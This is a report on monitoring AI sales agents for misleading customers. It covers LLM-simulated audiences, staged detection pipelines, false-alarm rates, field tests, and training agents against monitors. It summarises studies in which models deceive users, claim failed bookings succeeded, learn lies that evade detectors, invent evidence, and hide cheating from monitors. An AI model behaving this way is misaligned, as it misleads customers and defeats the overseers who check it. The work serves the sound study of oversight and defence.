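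However, shopping agents' mistakes are correlated. Among a hundred thousand hurried people, many will read a sentence correctly and the rest will misread it in different ways. But if 30% of guests use the same shopping agent and an update makes it drop the words "at this price", nearly all of those guests could receive the same false report on the same day. Such an update could make an accurate audience model wrong within a day, so a monitor would have to repeat its tests whenever a widely used shopping agent changed.

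## Whether language models can stand in for the audience

A booking site can't survey travellers about every message its agent writes, but it can ask a language model how they would react. One way is to prompt the model to play many different guests, show each one the message and count the answers. Researchers call such a group a silicon sample, and the description that defines each member a persona. The site can also show the model a real conversation and ask what the guest in it now believes. Or it can ask for the whole distribution, for example how many guests in 100 would conclude that the hotel is nearly full.

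### Predicting a change of belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions with what people came to believe. Its dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 adults in the US and UK. Each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Before and after a conversation of five to ten rounds, they rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

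The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four of them, GPT-4o had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. These four varied in whether the goal was harmful or beneficial to the user and whether the model tailored its messages to the user's profile. The other two conditions had no hidden goal, one with tailoring and one without. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the hidden goal was harmful.

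Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (−0.049 to 0.039), while the ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that more manipulative cues did not reliably mean more influence. The correlations may be weak partly because the measure of belief change also includes people who moved away from the agent's goal or simply placed the slider differently the second time.

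Direct prediction worked better. Four models read each transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes in rating correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, with a root-mean-square error of 20 to 22 points.

Those errors are large compared with the changes. The average change was 15.7 points, so a program that always predicted no change would have an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 had smaller average errors, at 14.3 and 15.6 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had larger ones, at 15.9 and 16.6. The models could still partly predict who would move and in which direction.

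Adding the participant's age, income, personality scores and moral values did not consistently improve the models' predictions. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, while the others barely changed. GPT-4o did best, at 0.54, when the agent had a harmful goal and tailored its messages, which is the case a monitor most needs to catch. Llama, however, made larger errors when the goal was harmful, because it overestimated how much people would change their minds.

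All four models date from 2024 or 2025. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-5.5, on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The models judged each reply separately in 3,016 pairs, each containing one successful and one unsuccessful reply. Agreement between the models and the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Between 41% and 46% of the judgements were wrong, compared with 50% expected by chance. People might not be much better at predicting what changes a stranger's mind, but a monitor that relied on these judgements would do only slightly better than chance.

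The models also underestimated replies that relied on emotion alone, predicting that they would change 24% of posters' minds when they actually changed 42%. Only 1% of the replies were of this kind, so the figures are rough. If sales messages show the same gap, simulated guests will underestimate how persuasive messages are when they frighten or shame people.

The prompt also affected the judgements. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite falsely predicted a change of mind in 37.6% of its judgements when it took the role of the poster, but in only 8.6% when it judged as an outside observer. An operator could therefore make the same message look dangerous or harmless by rewording the question.

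### Recipients who are too easily convinced

Simulated recipients can also react to messages that should persuade nobody. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had an automatic persuader repeat a single sentence saying that the claim under discussion was true, or that it was false. On average, the repeated sentence moved ordinary role-played recipients more than GPT-5's real arguments did. In one conversation about whether governments should be able to censor the internet, it moved the recipient's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments left the same recipient at 0.03.

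Moore and colleagues built an alternative that stores the recipient's beliefs as linked probabilities. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, a fixed rule updates the probabilities, and the model then writes the reply. The repeated sentence persuaded this recipient less than GPT-5 did. Which persuader looked strongest also depended on the recipient. Out of six, the repeated sentence ranked first or second with ordinary role-played recipients and last with the structured one.

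An LLM judge rated the structured recipient about as human-like as real participants (81 out of 100, compared with 80), while ordinary role play scored about 64. But a monitor needs to predict what people will believe, and in a small comparison with real people's final beliefs, the three simulators had nearly the same error.

### Replicating studies of lay judgement

A model that correctly says an advertisement is misleading may only be repeating case law from its training data. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tried to avoid this problem by running experiments on models as if they were people. Each session had no memory of the others, so it could serve as a separate participant. Arbel assigned sessions to different versions of a scenario and compared the answers. If people judge one version more harshly than another, the models should too, even if their scores differ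 from people's.

Arbel replicated three studies of how ordinary people reason about law, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The first, by Christopher Jaeger, asked how negligent someone was for skipping a precaution. In the second, by Roseanna Sommers, a shopper buys an item only for the reward points, and the clerk lies about either the points or what the item is. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the shopper, yet they thought the shopper consented more when the lie was about the points than when it was about the item. Legal doctrine would suggest less consent, so a model that only reproduced doctrine should fail to match people's answers.

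| Comparison | Difference among people | Difference among models |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence of skipping a precaution that 90% take, rather than 10% (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Negligence of skipping a cheap precaution, rather than a costly one | +1.11 (not significant) | +4.41 |
| Consent after a lie about points, rather than about the item (7-point scale) | +1.04 | +0.35 |
| Importance to the shopper of a lie about points, rather than about the item | +0.85 | +1.40 |

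The models got every direction right on average, but not the sizes.

The third study is closest to the hotel's cancellation cover. In it, a seller promises a customer that there is no fee, but the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 with every payment. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and thought it unfair. All eight models put the three judgements in the same order. Five gave scores closer to laypeople's than to those of legally trained respondents, but a five-to-three split could easily be due to chance.

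Memory may explain some of this, because the original studies appeared in 2020 and 2021 and the models may have learned their results in training. Separate sessions stop a model from adjusting one answer to fit another, but they do not remove what it has learned. Arbel accepts that leakage is possible.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. That makes them more useful for choosing between two wordings of a disclosure than for deciding whether enough people are misled. The models nearly doubled one human effect in the table and reduced another to a third of its size. If a simulation distorted the hotel message's invented misled share of 12.5% to the same degree, its estimate could fall anywhere from 4%, low enough to clear the message, to 24%, high enough to condemn it.

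In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) looked at the levels themselves. They asked 500 people and 26 models 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model, without a persona, gave its estimate of the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

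Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement and that no typical answer is wildly different. That seems too favourable to the models, because their answers were systematically higher or lower than people's on 19 of the 25 questions. The median person considered 10 days a reasonable time for the government to detain an immigrant before removal, while the median model answer was 90 days. People wanted a car maker to spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5%.

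Several of the gaps favoured governments or companies. A monitor with this bias might be too lenient towards the company that runs it, although none of the questions covered how a reader would understand an advertisement. The models' answers also resembled those of white, male, older and more educated participants slightly more than those of other groups. The models again dated from 2024 and 2025.

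### Right on average, too much alike

People's answers to the landlord question varied, while nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours. Patel and colleagues found a significant difference in spread between people's answers and the models' on 20 of the 25 questions. They list the typical distance from the median for 22 questions, and by that measure the models' answers varied less than people's on 13, equally on four and more on five.

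Most other research finds that simulated answers vary too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared simulated and human answers in four public datasets. It measured spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far answers typically lie from their average. In three datasets, the simulated spread was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 times the human spread. In the fourth, a political survey, it was 0.99 times. The simulations reproduced averages much better than spread. In the dataset the paper studied most closely, questions with higher human averages usually had higher simulated averages too (a correlation of 0.77).

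*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a shopping decision. It used a 2010 experiment on purchases of Korean instant noodles. The experiment was unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The models reproduced the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well, but none predicted the distribution of quantities bought better than a baseline that ignored the conditions and reused the overall human distribution. Some models that matched the human averages well predicted the distribution less accurately than this baseline.

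One possible cause is training on human preferences, which tends to make a model's answers less varied. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) calls this explanation plausible but unproven. Its title refers to a related problem, which is that a simulated respondent's answers follow too predictably from the persona, while real people who fit the same description, such as 61-year-old homeowners, disagree with one another.

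More detailed personas help only a little. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the difference between people a model could explain after removing each question's average. With no persona, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1%. Demographic details raised this to 2.2%, and a full record of the person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Most of the unexplained difference is not random, since people who answered the same questions again about four weeks later largely repeated their own pattern.

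In one dataset, fine-tuning a model on human answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the model then predicted individuals' answers less accurately. A company could still use such a model to estimate what share of a crowd will be misled. For checking an agent that writes to one guest at a time, the fine-tuned model would be worse than the original.

### What a narrow spread hides

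An accurate average might be enough for the EU's average-consumer benchmark, but not for the FTC's test, which also protects a misled minority.

Suppose guests who read the hotel message rate how full they think the hotel is from 0 to 100, and those who answer above 80 count as misled. If the ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, about 16% of guests are misled. A simulation with the same average but only 60% of the spread, a standard deviation of 12, would put about 5% above 80. Sellers in past US cases have lost at levels near 16% and won at levels near 5%, so the simulation would give the wrong answer even though its average is correct.

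Simulating more guests would not help, because it would only make the 5% estimate more precise. If the average guest were past the threshold for being misled, a narrow spread would instead overstate the share of people misled.

Groups with particular vulnerabilities are even harder to simulate. In the earlier invented example, 17.5% of guests concluded that the hotel was nearly full, but this was the most common answer only among anxious guests. A simulation that gave every guest their group's most common answer would report 5%. It would count all the anxious guests as misled and nobody else, missing the hurried guests, who made up more than half of those actually misled.

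The same simulation would exaggerate the harm of a message sent only to anxious guests, giving a figure of 100% instead of 80%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that simulated samples flatten or caricature groups. A simulated guest labelled "elderly" may seem confused by everything, even though most real 79-year-olds have decades of experience booking hotels.

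There are partial remedies. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* also cites evidence that models describe a group's distribution of answers better than they simulate it, so a monitor should probably estimate how many guests in 100 would be misled instead of simulating each of 100 guests. Using real survey answers can also help. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of retirement attitudes, simulated people built from such answers varied more than those built from demographics alone.

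### Better than one person's guess

Without a simulation, courts and regulators often rely on their own judgment or old data rather than a new survey. In 1999, Judge Kimba Wood ruled that no reasonable person would have taken a Pepsi commercial as a serious offer of a fighter jet. Arbel points out that Wood had no way to check this with the teenagers Pepsi was targeting. When the FTC reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old. Arbel cites an estimate that a federal survey costs $65,000.

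A company can test a message on a language model in seconds, then rerun the test after changing one word. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), simulations have predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. A compliance officer who thinks the phrase "at this price" is clear might learn otherwise from simulated guests who overlook it. Arbel thinks the case for simulation is strongest in legal tests that depend on what ordinary people understand, including whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer.

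Different human reviewers make at least partly different mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so agreement among several models may look like independent confirmation when they are all making the same error.

The problem gets worse if the agent and the simulated guests run on the same model. Suppose that model underestimates how strongly people react to guilt. The monitor will pass guilt-inducing messages, real guests will respond to them, and an agent rewarded for real sales will learn to write more of them. If training also penalises the agent for each flag, it may learn to write messages that mislead real guests but not simulated ones. A monitor built on another company's model would help somewhat, but less than one might expect, because the models have much in common.

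### What a company would have to check

Before relying on simulated guests, a company should compare them with real ones. The booking site should run copy tests on a varied sample of the agent's messages, each with a neutral control, and have the simulation predict the results before anyone sees them. The messages should be new, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. The comparison should cover the share of people misled as well as the average rating.

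The simulation should also be compared with simple alternatives, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recommends. A simulation that can't beat them adds nothing, but it can give the false impression that people were consulted. In PUPPET, predicting no change at all gave a lower average error than two of the four models. In all four of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, giving everyone the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than the language model.

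The company can easily find some of the simulation's faults without human participants. It can change the order of the answer options, reword the question without changing its meaning, or send a message that only repeats a claim. If the estimate changes a lot, the simulation is reacting to something that would hardly affect a guest.

Vulnerable groups need their own tests, which are expensive. If 5% of guests are anxious about missing out, the site would have to screen about 10,000 people to find 250 for the hotel message and 250 for the control. Without this data, the site has no basis for saying the simulation works for those guests. A stricter fixed rule for messages sent to them might be better than an untested estimate.

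If the simulation has a consistent error, such as regularly giving 5% when surveys show 16%, the company could correct for it by lowering the monitor's threshold. But the correction holds only for the kinds of message in the test, and an agent that is still learning will produce new kinds. The company would need to repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the agent or replaces the model behind the simulated guests. It should also record the model version, prompts and personas so that a regulator can run the test again. Arbel wants courts to disclose the same details if they use such evidence.

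The booking site has one advantage over a court or a regulator, because real guests read its messages every day. While comparing bookings after the hotel message and the control, it could ask a small random sample of guests, just before payment, how many rooms they think the hotel has left, and then tell them the correct number. If guests who had answered two then booked at the same rate as the others, that would be some evidence that the mistake hadn't mattered to them.

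## Running the tests together on live messages

A company with all of these checks still has to decide what order to run them in and which ones may block a message before the customer reads it. Few are accurate enough to block messages. A record check can prove a claim false, but a cue label or a simulated guest only gives someone a reason to look more closely.

### Five stages

The booking site could run the fast, exact checks on every message and the slower, less certain ones only on messages where the agent tries to sell something.

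| Stage | Takes in | Returns | Cost | May it stop a message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed practices and records | The message, stock, contract and tool logs | A mismatch and the record that proves it | A model call to extract claims, then fast lookups | Yes, or rewrite it |
| Legal presumptions | The extracted claims, the operator's instructions, past complaints | Which false impressions the law would presume to be material | Very little | No, but it can add a disclosure |
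| Cue detection | The whole conversation | Cues, with the sentences that triggered them | One or more model calls | No, flag only |
| Audience estimate | The message, a neutral version and the guest's own words | A misled share with a range | Many model calls, plus surveys to check them | No, flag only |
| Human review | Everything above | A decision and sometimes a new rule | Minutes of paid time | Yes |

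The first two stages would confirm the hotel message's room count, add the later charge for the cover and presume that the charge matters to guests. The cue judge would label the sentence about the rooms as scarcity. The audience estimate might then put the share of people misled anywhere from 4 to 24%, which is too wide a range to decide the case, so a person would have to.

If the reviewer decides that such messages must also mention the similar rooms at other prices, the site can add that rule to the record check. Later messages of this kind then won't need a reviewer.

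Live chat leaves little time to run these tests. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a field trial of Javo, a sales agent made by the author's own company, on 100 websites, 22 of them for hotels or holiday rentals. A filter compared every price, discount and policy statement with the site's data before the customer saw it, and the trial logged any reply that took more than eight seconds as a timeout. No human reviewer can work that fast, so reviewers will read most flagged messages after the customer has. The site could hold a flagged message for review when a mistake might seriously harm the customer, for example if she has mentioned debts or an illness.

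The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) already divides the work between software and people. According to its web page *Active Ad Monitoring system*, the software processed more than 60 million ads in 2025 and flagged possible breaches, and experts decided what to do about them. Financial firms may be required to keep people involved. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) takes a report by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, to mean that FINRA expects some human oversight or adapted quality testing when a firm uses generative AI for supervision. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, adds that a chatbot's outputs may count as communications that a broker has to review and keep.

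### What the stages cost

An LLM judge costs money for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares a monitor that reads each message once with one that rereads the whole conversation at every turn. The cost of rereading grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 20 messages of 100 tokens each, the first monitor reads 2,000 tokens and the second reads 21,000. For 40 messages, the figures are 4,000 and 82,000.

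Some violations show only in the whole conversation. As a compromise, the booking site could check each message with a test that takes little compute and have the judge read the full conversation only twice, once before the guest pays and once when the chat ends.

Running a cheap check first saves money if it can settle most cases. In *StepShield* (2026), which concerns agents that go beyond their instructions, fixed rules settled 74.2% of steps and left the rest to an LLM judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites similar results for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. A probe backed by a language model achieved most of the language model's accuracy and cost little more than the probe alone. But a booking site that rents its model from another company usually can't see those signals, so it would have to use rules for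 the first check.

The judge will probably have to review a larger share of sales messages than of the steps in *StepShield*. The site can safely skip the later stages for "Check-in starts at 3 pm", but not for every message that passes the record check, because the hotel's room count also passes and still needs the later stages.

Human time costs far more than automated monitoring. A conversation with Javo cost 6 US cents, including monitoring, compared with $3.40 for one with the sites' own chat staff. At $20 an hour, one minute of a reviewer's time costs 33 cents, more than five times as much as a conversation with Javo.

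### Most flags will be wrong

Suppose the booking site's agent sends a million messages, and 0.5% of them break a rule. A detector catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages.

| | Violations | Lawful messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 49,750 | 53,750 |
| Passed | 1,000 | 945,250 | 946,250 |

Only 4,000 of the 53,750 flags, or about 7%, are correct. A reviewer spending two minutes on each flag would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

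These figures are invented, but a real detector, described in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), would do about as badly. It looks for agents that report success on a task they have failed. When it flagged 10% of cases, it found 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were right, so about 7% of the cases were false reports. If only 0.5% of cases were false reports, about 6% of its flags would be right. The paper calls the detector a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor.

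Violations can also be much rarer than 0.5%. After ruling against airlines' claims to be sustainable, the ASA monitored about 140,000 ads and found five clear breaches. The invented detector would have caught four of them and raised about 7,000 false alarms. In Tannenbaum's trial, human auditors found that 0.15% of Javo's turns contained unsupported claims and 0.01% contained banned pressure tactics, such as false scarcity. GPT-5.2 with the same tools had rates of 0.56% and 0.05%.

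Rates this low are hard to measure. The auditors read a random sample of 2,000 Javo conversations, with a median of eight messages. If half of those messages came from the agent, a rate of 0.01% would be about one agent turn in the whole sample. The auditors also looked for false scarcity, so they would not have flagged the hotel's accurate room count.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more violations. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) also found this trade-off across language models. GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast rarely flagged harmless behaviour, while GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed less misbehaviour but raised somewhat more false alarms. The booking site's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4% for half of its flags to be right while still catching 80% of violations.

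Adding another stage can reduce false flags. Suppose the audience estimate confirms 70% of the cue judge's correct flags and only 10% of its false ones. That leaves 2,800 violations and 4,975 lawful messages for the reviewer, so 36% of the remaining flags are correct. But the system now misses 2,200 of the 5,000 violations, up from 1,000. The gain also depends on the two stages making different mistakes, which is unlikely if the same language model runs both.

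The site also needs to know what its monitor misses. In this example, about one in 950 of the messages the monitor passes breaks a rule, so reviewers would have to read thousands of them, chosen at random, to estimate that rate with any confidence.

### When blocking is worth it

If the site blocked everything the detector flagged, it would stop about 12 lawful messages for each unlawful one. If one in 50 of those lawful messages would have led to a booking, the site would lose about 995 bookings. Blocking could also hurt guests, because someone who never sees an accurate warning that a trade fair is filling the hotel may arrive in town with nowhere to sleep.

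One way to set the threshold is to compare the two kinds of harm. If a flag has a probability *p* of being right, an unlawful message does harm H and blocking a lawful one does harm L, then blocking does more good than harm when

p · H > (1 − p) · L.

With *p* at 7.4%, H has to be more than 12 times L. A message that pushes an indebted guest towards an expensive loan could easily meet that condition, but a hint that rooms are running out probably wouldn't. Adding a missing price does almost no harm to a lawful message, so the site can rewrite a message on much weaker evidence than it needs to block one. The formula is for handling uncertain flags and doesn't justify sending a message that the site knows is deceptive.

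A monitor can also warn the customer without changing the message. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot used a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 turns. A separate model read each turn, and in some conditions an animated dog barked when the model found a dark pattern. Participants who saw these warnings followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the group without a monitor. Requiring participants to write a reply to each warning gave no clear extra benefit.

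The warnings might work less well on a real site. In the experiment, more than a third of the chatbot's turns were manipulative. But at the booking site's rates, about 13 in 14 warnings would be false, and guests would soon ignore them. A booking site has little reason to warn customers about its own agent, so such a tool would more likely come from a browser maker or a consumer group.

Four in five participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study never flagged a manipulative turn, even though they always had a button for doing so. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving well.

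### Measuring distortion across many conversations

The site has to measure material distortion across thousands of guests, because nobody can see what one guest would have done after a different message. It randomly assigns each guest to receive either the agent's messages as written or versions that keep the facts but remove the urgency and the appeals to what others do.

Suppose 30% of guests book after neutral wording, and the site wants to detect a rise to 31.5%. The number of guests needed in each group is

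n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two booking rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Putting in the numbers gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2158) / 0.000225 ≈ 14,800,

or about 15,000 with a small allowance for unusable records. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a rise of 0.75 points would take about 59,000 guests per group. A test that finds no effect may simply have been too small.

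The site should randomise guests rather than messages, because one guest may receive several messages and return the next day. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a field test of sales agents that also randomises by visitor. Another problem is that a room booked by someone in one group is no longer available to the other. Tannenbaum planned to record the dates on which hotels sold out and repeat the analysis without those dates.

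An increase in bookings does not prove distortion. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent, but good advice sells rooms too. The test is more informative if the site also asks a sample of guests what they believe before they pay. If the agent's wording raises both bookings and mistaken beliefs about the rooms, distortion becomes a likely explanation. An increase in bookings alone might come from honest persuasion or from pressure that involves no false belief. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* also proposes tracking returns, complaints, disclosure of the total cost and how often the agent made unsuitable sales. For the cancellation cover, the most useful figure might be how many guests cancel as soon as they notice the first charge.

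The site should also analyse anxious guests separately. About 430 anxious guests per group would be enough to detect the invented 9-point rise in their bookings, and each group of 15,000 would include about 750. But the site has to identify these guests from what they wrote before the message, because the message may change how anxious they seem.

### Is it acceptable to run such a test?

With the earlier invented figures, sending the hotel message to 15,000 guests would mislead about 1,875 of them and produce 225 bookings they would not otherwise have made. The test is hard to defend if the site writes a misleading message in order to run it. It is easier to defend if the agent already sends such messages to everyone, since the test then gives half the guests neutral wording instead of the suspect version.

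Getting informed consent is difficult because guests who know that the test concerns scarcity claims will read those claims more carefully. Tannenbaum relied on each site's privacy notice and consent banner, and does not claim external ethics approval. Dismissing a banner is hardly agreeing to take part in a sales experiment. The trial did have rules for stopping early, such as pausing an agent if complaints rose above three times a site's usual rate or if one incident risked serious harm to a consumer.

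Researchers can instead recruit volunteers and explain the purpose afterwards. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had participants choose a book with an AI shopping assistant. When the assistant only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one. When it had instructions to promote them and hide the promotion, 40.7% did. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants reconsider whether to keep the book or take a dollar instead. The booking site could likewise tell guests about the other 38 rooms after the test and let them cancel without charge.

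A company may also avoid testing so that it can plead ignorance. That is a weak defence, because the FTC's presumptions and the AI Act's foreseeable-harm standard also cover what a company should have known.

### Training the agent against the monitor

A company may be tempted to use the monitor's verdicts in training by penalising the agent for each flag. It may also do this unintentionally if the agent learns from live sales, because a blocked message can't lead to a sale and the agent learns to write messages that get through. This does little harm with an exact record check, since the surest way to pass is to state the facts. With an uncertain cue judge, the agent may learn to write whatever the judge tends to miss, which is another reason to let such a judge only flag messages rather than block them.

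*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

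In another task, booking assistance, the booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour in several tasks and stopped the lies about bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it made the model look safer on the standard tests.

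Williams and colleagues used simulated users, citing the cost and ethics of experimenting on real people. Still, if an agent behaves badly with only 2% of guests, a random audit of 1,000 conversations will include about 20 with those guests. Auditors should deliberately read more conversations with guests who seem easy to influence.

Later work found that training against a detector can also produce honesty. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave a reward of 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3*d*, which is higher than the reward for the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. In practice, a model can learn to tell the lies the detector misses. In some runs, more than 85% of the final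 model's answers were deceptive. The models became honest when the detector was accurate enough or when training strongly penalised them for drifting from the original model. Training the model on a fixed set of answers, instead of letting it try out its own, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The closest evidence on persuasion comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). Two small Qwen3 models played prosecutors in historical London trials and used a fixed list of evidence to try to convince a juror, played by another language model. When the models were rewarded only for changing the juror's belief, the number of claims citing invented evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six when the juror was hard to convince.

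Wei and colleagues then deducted 0.3 from the reward for each type of bad tactic that an LLM judge found. This cut the use of such tactics by 55 to 57%, or by 61 to 72% when the models had first trained on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini. Training without the penalty raised the smaller model's effect on the juror by about 76% and more than doubled the larger model's, but with the penalty the gains were only 26 to 27%, or 31 to 49% with the clean examples.

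Coercive tactics fell more than distortion of the facts. One possible reason is that the penalty depended on whether a trial contained any invented evidence, so inventing more in the same trial did not increase it. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is real, because the judge that set the penalty apparently also measured the result. Training the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at it, but they kept inventing evidence.

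Training an agent to be honest doesn't always make it much worse at selling. Javo, whose training included examples of staying within a site's offers and catalogue, scored 7.01 out of 10 on a sales benchmark, compared with 7.13 for a version trained without them. However, those examples dealt with invented discounts and unsupported claims, and an agent can avoid both while still misleading people with true statements.

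### Changing the reward and keeping one monitor apart

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to work out when a penalty removes bad behaviour and when it only hides it. Let a success be worth 1. Cheating costs the agent *k* in effort, and concealing it costs a further *c*. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K, and withholds the reward when it catches either. Then

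- open cheating earns 1 − d_O − k; and
- concealed cheating earns 1 − d_K − c − k.

Suppose both costs are 0.05 and the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but 30% of concealed cheating. Open cheating then earns 0.05 and concealed cheating earns 0.60. If honest work can succeed, it may still earn more than 0.60, in which case the penalty deters cheating. If honest work can't succeed, concealed cheating earns more than giving up unless the monitor catches more than 90% of it. For example, a sales agent may have no honest message that would sell travel insurance to a guest who already has it.

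Hochberg's first alternative is to remove the reward for cheating, even when no one detects the cheating. The booking site could credit the agent with a sale of cover only if the guest confirms it on day 14, after a reminder of the price. The agent would then gain nothing from guests who had misunderstood the word "free". A second alternative is to reward honest reports that a task can't succeed, such as telling the insured guest that she doesn't need the cover. The site would have to check some of these reports, or the agent might give up on guests who would have wanted the cover.

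Nobody has tested the model's conditions in language model training, but Hochberg's analysis of published data is partly reassuring about penalties. It covers 266 training runs in which coding models could cheat by passing a visible test while failing hidden ones. Large gaps between visible and hidden test results appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the highest penalty. Low detector scores did not reliably indicate small gaps, since 33 of the 67 runs that looked clean on two versions of the score had gaps of more than 10 percentage points.

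Hochberg therefore recommends a second monitor that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions of the model. If the training monitor's flags fall and the second monitor's do not, the agent may have learned to hide its behaviour. Suppose the training monitor flags 0.4% of messages and catches 20% of concealed violations, while the second flags 0.9% and catches 70%. If both flag the same number of other messages, concealed violations make up (0.9 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 1% of messages. The calculation fails if one monitor raises more false alarms than the other, so people have to check both against messages they have read themselves. Agreement between the monitors is weak evidence if both miss the same kinds of violation.

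Hochberg notes that OpenAI keeps its misalignment monitors separate in this way and doesn't change the rewards of training samples they flag. A second language model would give the booking site a somewhat independent monitor, but a monitor that uses a different kind of evidence would be better. For example, the site could ask guests, just before they pay, how many rooms are left, and use their answers as evidence, as long as nobody trains the agent on those answers or uses them to pick its next version.
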